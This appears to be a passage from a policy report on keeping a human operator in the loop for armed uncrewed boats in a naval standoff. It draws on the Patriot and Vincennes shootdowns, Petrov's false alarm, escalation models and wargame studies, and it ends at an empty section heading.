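Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer without testing it. For an operator who always does this, c and s in the formula are both zero, so she makes the same mistakes as the default, but later. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked for decades on the Patriot air defence system, linked the bias to poor monitoring as well as poor decisions.

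Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, the ability to see what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Hawley wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervisors called in late are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take the right action. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

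The two problems make each other worse, because a supervisor who does not yet understand the scene has nothing to check the machine's answer against. A deadlocked boat requests help because it has no answer, which should reduce automation bias. But its request still contains labels, and if the software describes the other boat as "manoeuvring to ram", the operator may accept that description and choose her order accordingly.

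### One minute to doubt a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

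The software had classed the jet as a missile because its descent towards its base fitted the programmed description. That description covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery then sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

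The crew had about one minute to decide. Scharre notes that the battery had a human in the loop, who could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

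The crew also had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. It listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, but "autonomous" here means the crew had no direct link to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

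Friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that a Patriot crew that trusted every alarm could often have been wrong, even if the software rarely made mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong about 31% of the time. In fact, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies at sea if hostile approaches are rare and harmless ones are common.

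The Tornado case is better evidence of how training affects decisions than of how much time an operator would have in a deadlock, because an operator rarely has to decide within a minute when two boats are motionless. The crew followed their procedures, and US Central Command's inquiry, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence.

### An order that meant more than its author intended

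After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to add a second human check. They had Patriot units put launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The reported missile was a false track created by radar interference. The interceptor's seeker apparently searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

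Accounts of the false track differ. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and passed the error to the battalion's control centre. In both accounts, people believed a nonexistent missile was real, and the check failed because the officer misunderstood what his order would do.

This failure could easily happen in a standoff. Suppose an operator takes her boat's gun off safe as a precaution while she waits for a commander to call back. If the boat's rules allow it to return fire, she has also restored its ability to shoot back after a stray shot. More time would not prevent this mistake, but a screen that showed the effect of each order before she sent it might.

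An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the warning signs were much clearer in hindsight than at the time.

### What the Patriot inquiries changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to approve a shot in time, so in practice the rule removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

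The Army added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors began using similar incidents in training and teaching crews how to question the system's labels. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. In Britain, the reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to test its identification system with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure.

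Scharre considered Patriot's problems corrected by 2016. Hawley, who had watched the system more closely, disagreed a year later. He reported that courses were not substantially longer, soldiers still changed jobs before they became expert, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had found in its 2010 review that Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. A navy that adopts human fallback could repeat the mistake by buying the software and radio link first and leaving training until later.

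### Misreading correct data on the Vincennes

People can make bad decisions even when they have better information. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor. But the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis system and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers then ordered two missiles fired.

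According to Iran Chamber's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, data tapes showed the airliner sending a steady Mode III code, but people in the ship's control room reported a Mode II code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The crew of a nearby US warship, the Sides, identified the airliner as non-hostile seconds before the launch, which makes it hard to blame the machine alone.

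Conditions on the Vincennes were much worse than those an operator on shore would face. The ship was fighting a surface battle, and bullets were striking its hull. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* describes the ship leaning so far as it turned that the crew struggled to stand. The captain had seven minutes from the airliner's take-off, close to the hypothetical eight-minute time budget for the boats.

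Opinions differ on why the Vincennes crew got it wrong. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) groups the Vincennes with Patriot as a case of too much trust in a machine. This does not fit well with newspaper accounts of the official inquiry, because a crew that trusted the altitude readings would have seen the aircraft climbing. Stress and the expectation of an attack better explain why the crew missed the climb. Kania also blames a complicated display, and the Pentagon's response partly supports her. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* lists new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators among the planned changes.

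The danger in a standoff is that an operator sees what she expects to see. After a week of threats between the two governments, she might mistake a drifting boat for one starting an attack run. She would not fear for her own life, which should help her judgment, but the case does not show how much.

### Petrov's five missiles

Unlike the Patriot crews, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer at a missile warning centre, rejected his system's warning. On 26 September 1983, his computers indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov's instructions required him to report the attack to his superiors, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead. Satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

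According to Scharre, Petrov judged the missile warning false mainly because a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He knew this independently of the computer system, and he was also wary of the system because it was new. The Patriot crews could have checked their system's answer against their own knowledge in a similar way if the Army had taught them which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had.

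Many writers treat the Petrov case as proof that a human check works. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, a legal essay by Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, credits Petrov with averting nuclear war. Scharre is more careful, since nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded to a report of five missiles, and they might have doubted it too.

One correct override shows that c can be above zero, but it provides no evidence about s. An equally sceptical officer would have been dangerous if the missiles had been real. Kania points out that another officer might have trusted the warning, so the result depended on who was on duty. An operator facing a deadlock may also lack a test as simple as Petrov's, since a motionless boat reveals little about its government's plans.

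### Who may give which order

Authority to override can belong to the operator, her commander or a political leader. Moving a decision upwards gives it to someone who can answer for the consequences and may know about other events, such as talks between the two governments, but it takes longer.

Patriot's history shows both sides of this trade-off. Before the Tornado was lost, the rules let a battery fire in self-defence without asking anyone, which saved time but left a very large decision to a crew with a poor view of the airspace. After the second loss, the Air Force's rule made clear who was responsible but made the weapon too slow for its main task. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes a compromise in which crews may respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but follow different rules for aircraft and cruise missiles, which move more slowly.

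For the boats, it makes more sense to sort decisions by how easily someone could reverse them. The following division is only an illustration.

| Order | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put weapons on safe and hold | Operator | She can reverse it in seconds |
| Back away by a few hundred metres | Operator, within limits set beforehand | The boat can return, and its government keeps its claim |
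| Move closer or block the other boat | Commander | The rival may read it as an attack |
| Leave the disputed water | Commander or minister | It may weaken a legal claim |
| Fire first | Head of government | It could start a war |

Under this scheme the operator can de-escalate at once, and riskier orders take longer. The scheme would not help if de-escalating were the mistake, for example if the rival used the pause to board the boat.

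Adding a more senior person does not necessarily catch more errors. If an operator misses 40% of the machine's mistakes, and a commander who looks at the evidence independently also misses 40%, together they miss only 16%. But if the commander sees only the operator's summary, he may miss nearly everything she missed. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, relied on bad information when he said publicly that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor. Investigators later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

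Operators also need to know what will happen to them if they are wrong. Jensen and Sharp want every autonomous weapon to have a command pathway for people to take back control. They would hold a person responsible for an unjustified override, but not for one that was reasonable at the time and turned out badly. They also expect people to hesitate before overruling a machine that is usually right. Punishment for bad overrides could increase that hesitation unless commanders also punish people who accept an obviously bad answer from the machine.

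The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The released records of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) include a memorandum approving the inquiry, which orders the withdrawal of the only administrative censure it mentions. The Army board was harsher in the F/A-18 case, where it recommended a reprimand. An operator comparing the two cases would struggle to tell which kind of mistake her superiors would forgive.

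### Keep the human check or certify the machine?

People have drawn opposite conclusions about human control from these accidents. Missy Cummings, the robotics researcher who wanted stronger backup for robotaxis, is a former US Navy fighter pilot. She argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that asking people to make quick decisions with incomplete information during a battle is "very far from meaningful human control".

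In one of her examples, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. Many people were in the loop, and one investigation counted 130 human errors.

Cummings would replace the last-minute check with certification at two levels. Senior people would decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and follows its rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against buildings and bridges.

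Certification would not remove human error, since people would still choose the targets. In 1999 a US aircraft accurately bombed the coordinates it was given in Belgrade, but they were for the Chinese embassy, not the intended target, a supply warehouse nearby. Cummings accepts this but says it is at least clear who was accountable.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He writes that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he would still not let it make the decision, because close combat depends on reading people's intentions.

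Scharre offers a different reason for keeping a person involved. A human who approves each attack can stop after the first mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon might repeat it until it runs out of ammunition, and every weapon with the same software might do the same. Certification makes a failure less likely but does not limit how large it can be. Cummings could answer that the Patriot crews were also supposed to stop errors, and that a person who approves whatever appears on the screen will repeat mistakes too.

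It is disputed whether the law of armed conflict requires human input into lethal decisions. Jensen and Sharp report that some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross interpret it that way. Others argue that it requires competent analysis, whether by a person or a machine.

The two sides disagree less about present weapons than their slogans suggest. Cummings wrote that people were still needed when targets were moving or unexpected, because image recognition was unreliable and nobody knew how to certify it. Her examples of software failure date from 2019 and may be out of date, but certification also requires realistic tests. Ramos accepts that autonomy may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean. His concession is limited, because even when two boats in empty water are easy to identify, their governments' intentions are still hard to judge, and he thinks machines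 cannot judge intentions.

A boat's behavior in a deadlock is particularly hard to certify. Even if a navy could test its boat against the rival's real software, engineers would need an agreed right answer to score the results against, and two competent admirals might disagree about whether the boat should leave. Narrower behavior looks easiest to certify, such as whether the boat holds its fire when its weapons are on safe.

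A navy can test its operators as strictly as its software. If an operator makes no bad overrides in n independent trials, the navy can be 95% confident that her true rate of bad overrides, s, is below about 3/n. Showing that s is under 1% would take 300 trials without a bad override, or 15 hours at three minutes each, which is feasible. Showing that it is under 0.1% would take 150 hours per operator, while software could run the same trials overnight. Operators also know during a test that a request is coming, so they will probably be more alert than they would be near the end of a quiet night shift.

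## How waiting creates pressure to escalate

An operator can choose the right order and still send it too late. While she waits for a photograph or a commander's permission, both boats burn fuel, their sensors keep running, and officials in both capitals decide what to do next. Any of these can turn the standoff into a fight.

### What can change while the boats hold

Sensor errors are the simplest danger. Each boat has a rule to fire back, so its software must keep checking whether the other has fired. Suppose it checks once a second and mistakes glare or a breaking wave for a shot once in every million checks. Over a day of 86,400 checks, each boat has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, and the pair about 16%. State A's operator can keep her boat from firing on a false alarm by putting its weapons on safe, but State B's boat could still fire on one.

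Faults also get harder to explain the longer a boat stays out. Panter points out in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* that an aerial drone returns to base within hours of an attempted hack, but an uncrewed ship may be at sea for much longer before a technician can examine it. If State A's boat starts to drift on its third day, State A may not know whether a pump has failed or State B has hacked the software.

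Low fuel sets a deadline, because State B could tow away a boat that runs out. Governments disagree about what they may do with such a craft. China called the US underwater drone it seized in 2016 a hazard to navigation, while the United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel", according to *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* by CNA, a US research organisation. CNA adds that an owner may act to recover or destroy a captured craft if its technology is sensitive, even with no crew to rescue.

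State A can send a relief boat before the fuel runs out, but State B then sees two boats. If State B responds with a crewed warship, the crew may be unsure how their standing orders on self-defence apply to an uncrewed boat, a problem that CNA also raises. Thomas Schelling described pressure to escalate on a much larger scale in a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reposted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026). In 1914, railways and army reserves made mobilisation both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would take to start one. Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft that Chinese defence officials may not know where an adversary's uncrewed vessels are or what they are doing, and so "have to assume the worst".

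Leaders can also commit themselves in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an "audience cost", a political penalty for retreating in front of others, and this penalty grows as the confrontation goes on. Suppose the penalty is 1 on the first day and grows by 1 each day, while the harm from a clash is 6. From the seventh day, a leader who weighs only these two harms prefers the clash.

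Audience costs can also help to prevent a war, because in Fearon's model they let each leader learn whether the other would really rather fight than settle. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes a continuing dispute over whether these costs exist and how to measure them. They also require an audience, and a standoff between two uncrewed boats may have none, because the boats can sit in disputed water for days without either government announcing it.

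### The advantage of the first salvo

The gravest pressure comes from the fleets behind the boats. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gave a formula for the number of ships that one salvo of missiles puts out of action. If force A fires at force B, B loses

(αA − b₃B) / b₁

ships, where A and B are the numbers of ships on each side. Each of A's ships fires α well-aimed missiles, each of B's can shoot down b₃ of them, and b₁ hits put one of B's ships out of action.

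Suppose each side has two destroyers. Each destroyer can fire four missiles and shoot down one, and two hits disable it. If one side fires first, it launches eight missiles. The defenders shoot down two, and the remaining six are more than enough to disable both their ships. The side that fires first therefore wins undamaged. If both sides fire at the same time, all four ships are disabled.

Firing first remains an advantage unless defences are very good. If each destroyer can shoot down three missiles, the first salvo disables one ship. The surviving ship can fire only four missiles back, and the other side can shoot down six. The first salvo fails only when each ship can shoot down four.

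Hughes developed the idea from the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could put roughly one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers struck first against two, they would disable both and lose none. If the two struck first, they would leave the other side with one carrier, which could no longer win. In a gradual gun battle, by contrast, the side with three ships would win, losing about three-quarters of one ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991) gives Midway as the obvious example of a battle the weaker force could win by finding the enemy first.

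This history is also a reason for caution. Before the war, naval planners expected one carrier's aircraft to destroy more than one enemy carrier, so they overestimated the reward for striking first. By 1944, US fighters and anti-aircraft guns were so effective that Hughes had to add defences to his formula to fit the results. The Center for Maritime Strategy objects that work on the defence values in these equations effectively stopped in 1994. Hughes himself said that such models cannot predict a battle, because nobody knows the right inputs until afterwards.

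Commanders may act on the belief that the first strike wins, whether or not it is true. CNAS expects this belief to make a crisis between the United States and China escalate quickly, since Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack and China's missiles would do the most damage to ships in port and aircraft on the ground. *Fear the First Strike*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, warns that leaders on both sides of the Pacific will feel pressure to strike first.

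Two patrol boats can set off this fear, even though they would not decide a naval war. Panter notes that small uncrewed craft will mostly serve as scouts and sensors, which makes them attractive first targets for a state that wants to blind its enemy. If State B sinks State A's boat to end a tiresome standoff, State A's admirals may read it as the start of a larger attack and feel they have minutes to use their missiles or lose them. Panter sees the same danger with nuclear weapons. If uncrewed craft with sonar seem to have found nearly all of a country's missile submarines, its leaders may fear losing their ability to retaliate, even though the craft carry no weapons.

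Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive an attack and so did not need to fire at the first alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he wanted strategic forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory". Likewise, a navy whose ships can absorb a first salvo can give an operator more time to decide how to respond to a boat.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple model puts the dangers of waiting on one scale. Suppose events that would cause escalation occur at a constant rate of λ per minute, and help takes T minutes. In a short time t, the chance that no such event occurs is about 1 − λt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole wait gives e^(−λT), so the chance that escalation comes before help is

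1 − e^(−λT)

At λ = 0.02 per minute, or one event every 50 minutes on average, the probability of at least one event during the wait is about 10% for a 5-minute wait and 45% for a 30-minute wait.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the operator's better judgement makes up for this risk. Suppose an instant automatic default goes wrong 15% of the time, a human decision goes wrong 5% of the time, and all bad outcomes are equally severe.

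1. Waiting ends well if no escalating event occurs and the operator then decides correctly, which has a probability of 0.95e^(−λT).
2. The automatic default ends well with a probability of 0.85.
3. The two are equal when e^(−λT) = 0.85/0.95, which gives λT ≈ 0.111.

At λ = 0.02, the break-even wait is about 5.6 minutes. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured λ for a standoff between armed boats. The table shows how much the break-even wait changes with λ.

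| λ per minute | Average time between events | Escalation within 5 minutes | Escalation within 30 minutes | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 39% | 95% | 1.1 minutes |
| 0.02 | 50 minutes | 10% | 45% | 5.6 minutes |
| 0.005 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2% | 14% | 22 minutes |
| 0.001 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 0.5% | 3% | 1 hour 51 minutes |

The hypothetical time budget of nearly eight minutes would be too long at λ = 0.02. It would be acceptable if escalating events came less often than about once every 70 minutes. If the operator also needed an hour to get permission, the total delay would be acceptable only if these events came less than once every ten hours.

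A navy could estimate λ by estimating the rate of each independent danger and adding the rates together. The false alarms in the sensor example contribute only about 0.00012 per minute for the two boats combined. If they were the only danger, it would be worth waiting up to 15 hours. A λ as high as 0.02 therefore corresponds to a tense crisis, with warships on the way and officers expecting an attack.

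The break-even point also depends on which mistakes do the most harm. If an escalation does five times as much harm as a wrong decision, the break-even point at λ = 0.02 falls from 5.6 minutes to about one minute. If the default's mistakes instead do three times as much harm as either an escalation or an operator's error, it rises to about 27 minutes.

The danger may also grow with time, as fuel runs down and leaders make speeches. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.001 every minute, the chance of escalation is about 1% in the first five minutes, 36% in the first half hour and 83% in the first hour. The break-even wait is then about 15 minutes.

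The comparison assumes that the automatic default ends the standoff at once, as withdrawal does. A boat that holds by default faces the same dangers whether or not it has called the operator, so waiting for an answer adds no risk, and a faster answer shortens the time it is exposed.

### When waiting calms things down

A quiet deadlock harms nobody, and time may make it safer. The first minutes of an encounter could be the most dangerous, before either side knows how the other will behave. If λ starts at 0.02 but halves every ten minutes, the chance of escalation in the first half hour is about 22%, compared with 45% if λ stayed constant. The chance never rises above about 25%, however long the boats stay.

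Delay also gives leaders time for second thoughts. In 2019, Iran shot down a US Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he worried about escalation and proportionality. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. The essay describes the cyberattacks as escalation into another domain, but an automatic reprisal would have left no time to choose this milder response.

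Having no crew aboard can also make waiting easier. CNA suggests that commanders may show "tactical patience" when an uncrewed craft is in danger, because they can risk losing it. But Panter adds that some of these vessels may carry a small crew during the decades it takes to introduce them. A rival could fire on a boat it believed was empty and kill people.

History gives some support to the calmer view. Horowitz and colleagues found no known case of an accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions. They also cite a 1995 article in which Dan Reiter argued that preemptive wars almost never happen. CNAS agrees that few major wars have begun with an accident or a misunderstanding, but thinks the risk between the United States and China will be higher in future. This history comes from forces under much closer human control than the two boats, so it is weaker evidence about machines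 that fire back on their own.

### Blaming the machine

A malfunction, real or invented, can let leaders step back without seeming weak because, Leys argues, it leaves no one to blame and so no one to retaliate against. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace with prominent politicians aboard. Russia says the battery's autonomous targeting system may have failed, and nobody can check. Turkey demands that its NATO allies respond with force. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it cites the possible malfunction to call for inspections or a withdrawal of air defence batteries from the area.

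He acknowledges that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and may retaliate to protect their credibility. Iran's leaders did not believe the American explanation that the USS Vincennes had shot down an airliner by mistake. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the war fronts, according to The Forge. Later that month, Iran nevertheless accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq, so this disbelief did not lead to a wider war.

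Any government can easily claim a malfunction, even if it ordered the attack, so the claim is poor evidence of what happened. It helps prevent escalation mainly when both governments already want to avoid it. A second such claim in the same month would be harder to accept.

Human fallback weakens the excuse that a malfunction was to blame. Once an operator has answered the boat's request, her government can no longer truthfully say that nobody was involved. Even if she never answered, a rival that has watched the boats for six hours will assume that somebody had time to look. A claim of malfunction is most believable in the first few minutes, before a person could have stepped in.

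### The same delay in a runaway exchange

A longer wait in a deadlock raises the chance that damage will start, whereas in a runaway exchange the damage has already started and grows while the operator decides. If the damage doubles every minute, it reaches 16 times its initial level after four minutes and 256 times after eight, so halving an eight-minute delay reduces it by a factor of 16. In a deadlock with λ = 0.02, the same reduction in delay only cuts the chance of escalation from about 15% to 8%.

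Even four minutes may be too slow, so the boats need an automatic rule that stops or slows the exchange, such as a limit on how many shots they may fire without new orders. Like a one-sided pause, such a rule leaves a boat exposed if the other keeps shooting.

An exchange can escalate out of control even when people make the decisions. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew into Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down. As The Forge recounts, Israel then struck the airbase that had launched the drone, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. The Forge says it began because sending a drone carried little risk, which is plausible but rests on a guess about what Iranian commanders were thinking. The case shows that a fight over an uncrewed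 aircraft can soon involve crewed ones.

### Why delay leads armed forces to remove the operator

If human intervention takes eight minutes and the break-even wait is 5.6 minutes, a navy can hire more operators, give them more authority, or let the boat decide. The last option is often the cheapest, and it becomes more attractive as the software improves. For example, if better testing cut the default's error rate from 15% to 10%, the break-even wait at λ = 0.02 would fall to 2.7 minutes.

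Leys described autonomy as both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, because each side automates to keep up with the other. The model shows how this could happen in a standoff. State A removes its operator because she is too slow. State B no longer expects anyone to restrain State A's boat, so it gives its own boat more freedom to fire. If this doubles λ to 0.04, the break-even wait falls to 2.8 minutes. State B's operators, who might have responded in five minutes, would have been fast enough before but are now too slow as well.

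US doctrine is moving in this direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised guide to choosing targets, without announcing it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says the guide foresees a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. The guide says US forces "may" have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it describes a possible future rather than ordering anyone to remove operators now.

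A force can also keep its operators but give them too little time to do anything except agree. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In the model, hurrying an operator shortens T but may raise her error rate. If that rate reaches 15%, she decides no better than the automatic default, and even a short wait for her answer is a loss.

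Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state is more likely to accept risky automation when it fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also think automation can give leaders more time in a crisis if it processes information and passes on orders faster while people still make the decision.

The most useful automation for the two boats may be a rule that makes the wait safer. For example, State A's boat could put its weapons on safe and back away to two kilometres as soon as it signals for help. If this cuts λ from 0.02 to 0.005, the operator has 22 minutes instead of 5.6. State A has to accept that State B may move into the gap, and that State A's boat may have to push its way back.

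## What wargames and experiments have found

Wargames and survey experiments can show how people respond when they lose a machine instead of a crew, or when a rival threatens to let a computer decide. They cannot establish how often events during a standoff cause one side to escalate, which is the missing figure needed to calculate the break-even wait.

In a wargame, players act as commanders or national leaders in an invented crisis. Researchers run some games once, to explore what could go wrong, and others several times with one detail changed, to compare the results. A single exploratory game can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, but not how likely it is.

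### A war at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the US research institute RAND, draws on an exploratory game set in a future East Asia. In the game, China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could also make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

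The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy organisation, later published an account of the moves.

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. US and Japanese warships held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
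3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths.
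6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered some damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, although the US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account supports Wong's point about expectations better than RAND's point about speed. It does not identify any move that went wrong because it came too fast. It puts more weight on the one-ship blockade, which the US side could not interpret, and on how easy it felt to attack something with no crew. The United States and Japan took the most serious step, sinking the submarine, deliberately and after several rounds of provocation.

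The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The exercise near the Senkakus looks like an example, and it is the closest the game came to the two boats in disputed water. China's lack of reaction is hard to interpret. It may have noticed the signal and kept away because of it, or it may not have noticed, since a warship whose defences fire automatically looks the same from a distance as one whose crew must approve each shot.

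Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. Instead, there were human casualties, and "it was a different game after that". From this the researchers argued that escalation is much more likely, and mistakes do more harm, when machines make the decisions and mostly people are exposed than when people decide and mostly machines are exposed. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left China to choose when to escalate.

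Human fallback on an uncrewed boat is a version of the safer arrangement, so the argument supports it, though with some loss of initiative. But the argument rests on one game in which the two sides differed in many ways, including their aims. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which would give a government a reason to put sailors back in the disputed water.

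### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same game seven times and changed only the aircraft. The 28 participants had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team of three to five had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

Every team read that Katunia, a fictional state, had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the missile had killed all four people aboard.

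All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. "The gloves are off," said a colonel on one of these teams. None of the four drone teams recommended strikes, and an army officer on one of them said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." One drone team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, gave its drones fighter escorts and warned that it would use force next time.

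Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. Lin-Greenberg draws no statistical conclusion from the seven games, and they provide little evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

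He therefore surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived, so anger over a death can't be the whole explanation.

Several players on the drone teams still argued that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, a concern that was more common than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Two of the four teams left the wreckage in Katunia, one planned to ask for it back, and only one considered sending forces to recover it, provided the job was easy.

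These results apply fairly well to the two boats. If State B sank State A's boat, State A's officers would probably recommend something short of a strike. But the Predator had a remote pilot and had not spent two days blocking anyone. Nobody played Katunia, so no team faced an opponent that responded to its moves. The players were military advisers rather than elected leaders, who may care more about public opinion.

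Restraint may also encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones, and says another of his wargames demonstrated this. He adds that repeated losses could weaken restraint. This happened in the RAND game, where Japan and the United States lost an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft to China's campaign before they killed anyone. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, because Lin-Greenberg tested the response to one loss and RAND's players went through a series of them.

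### What governments did after real losses

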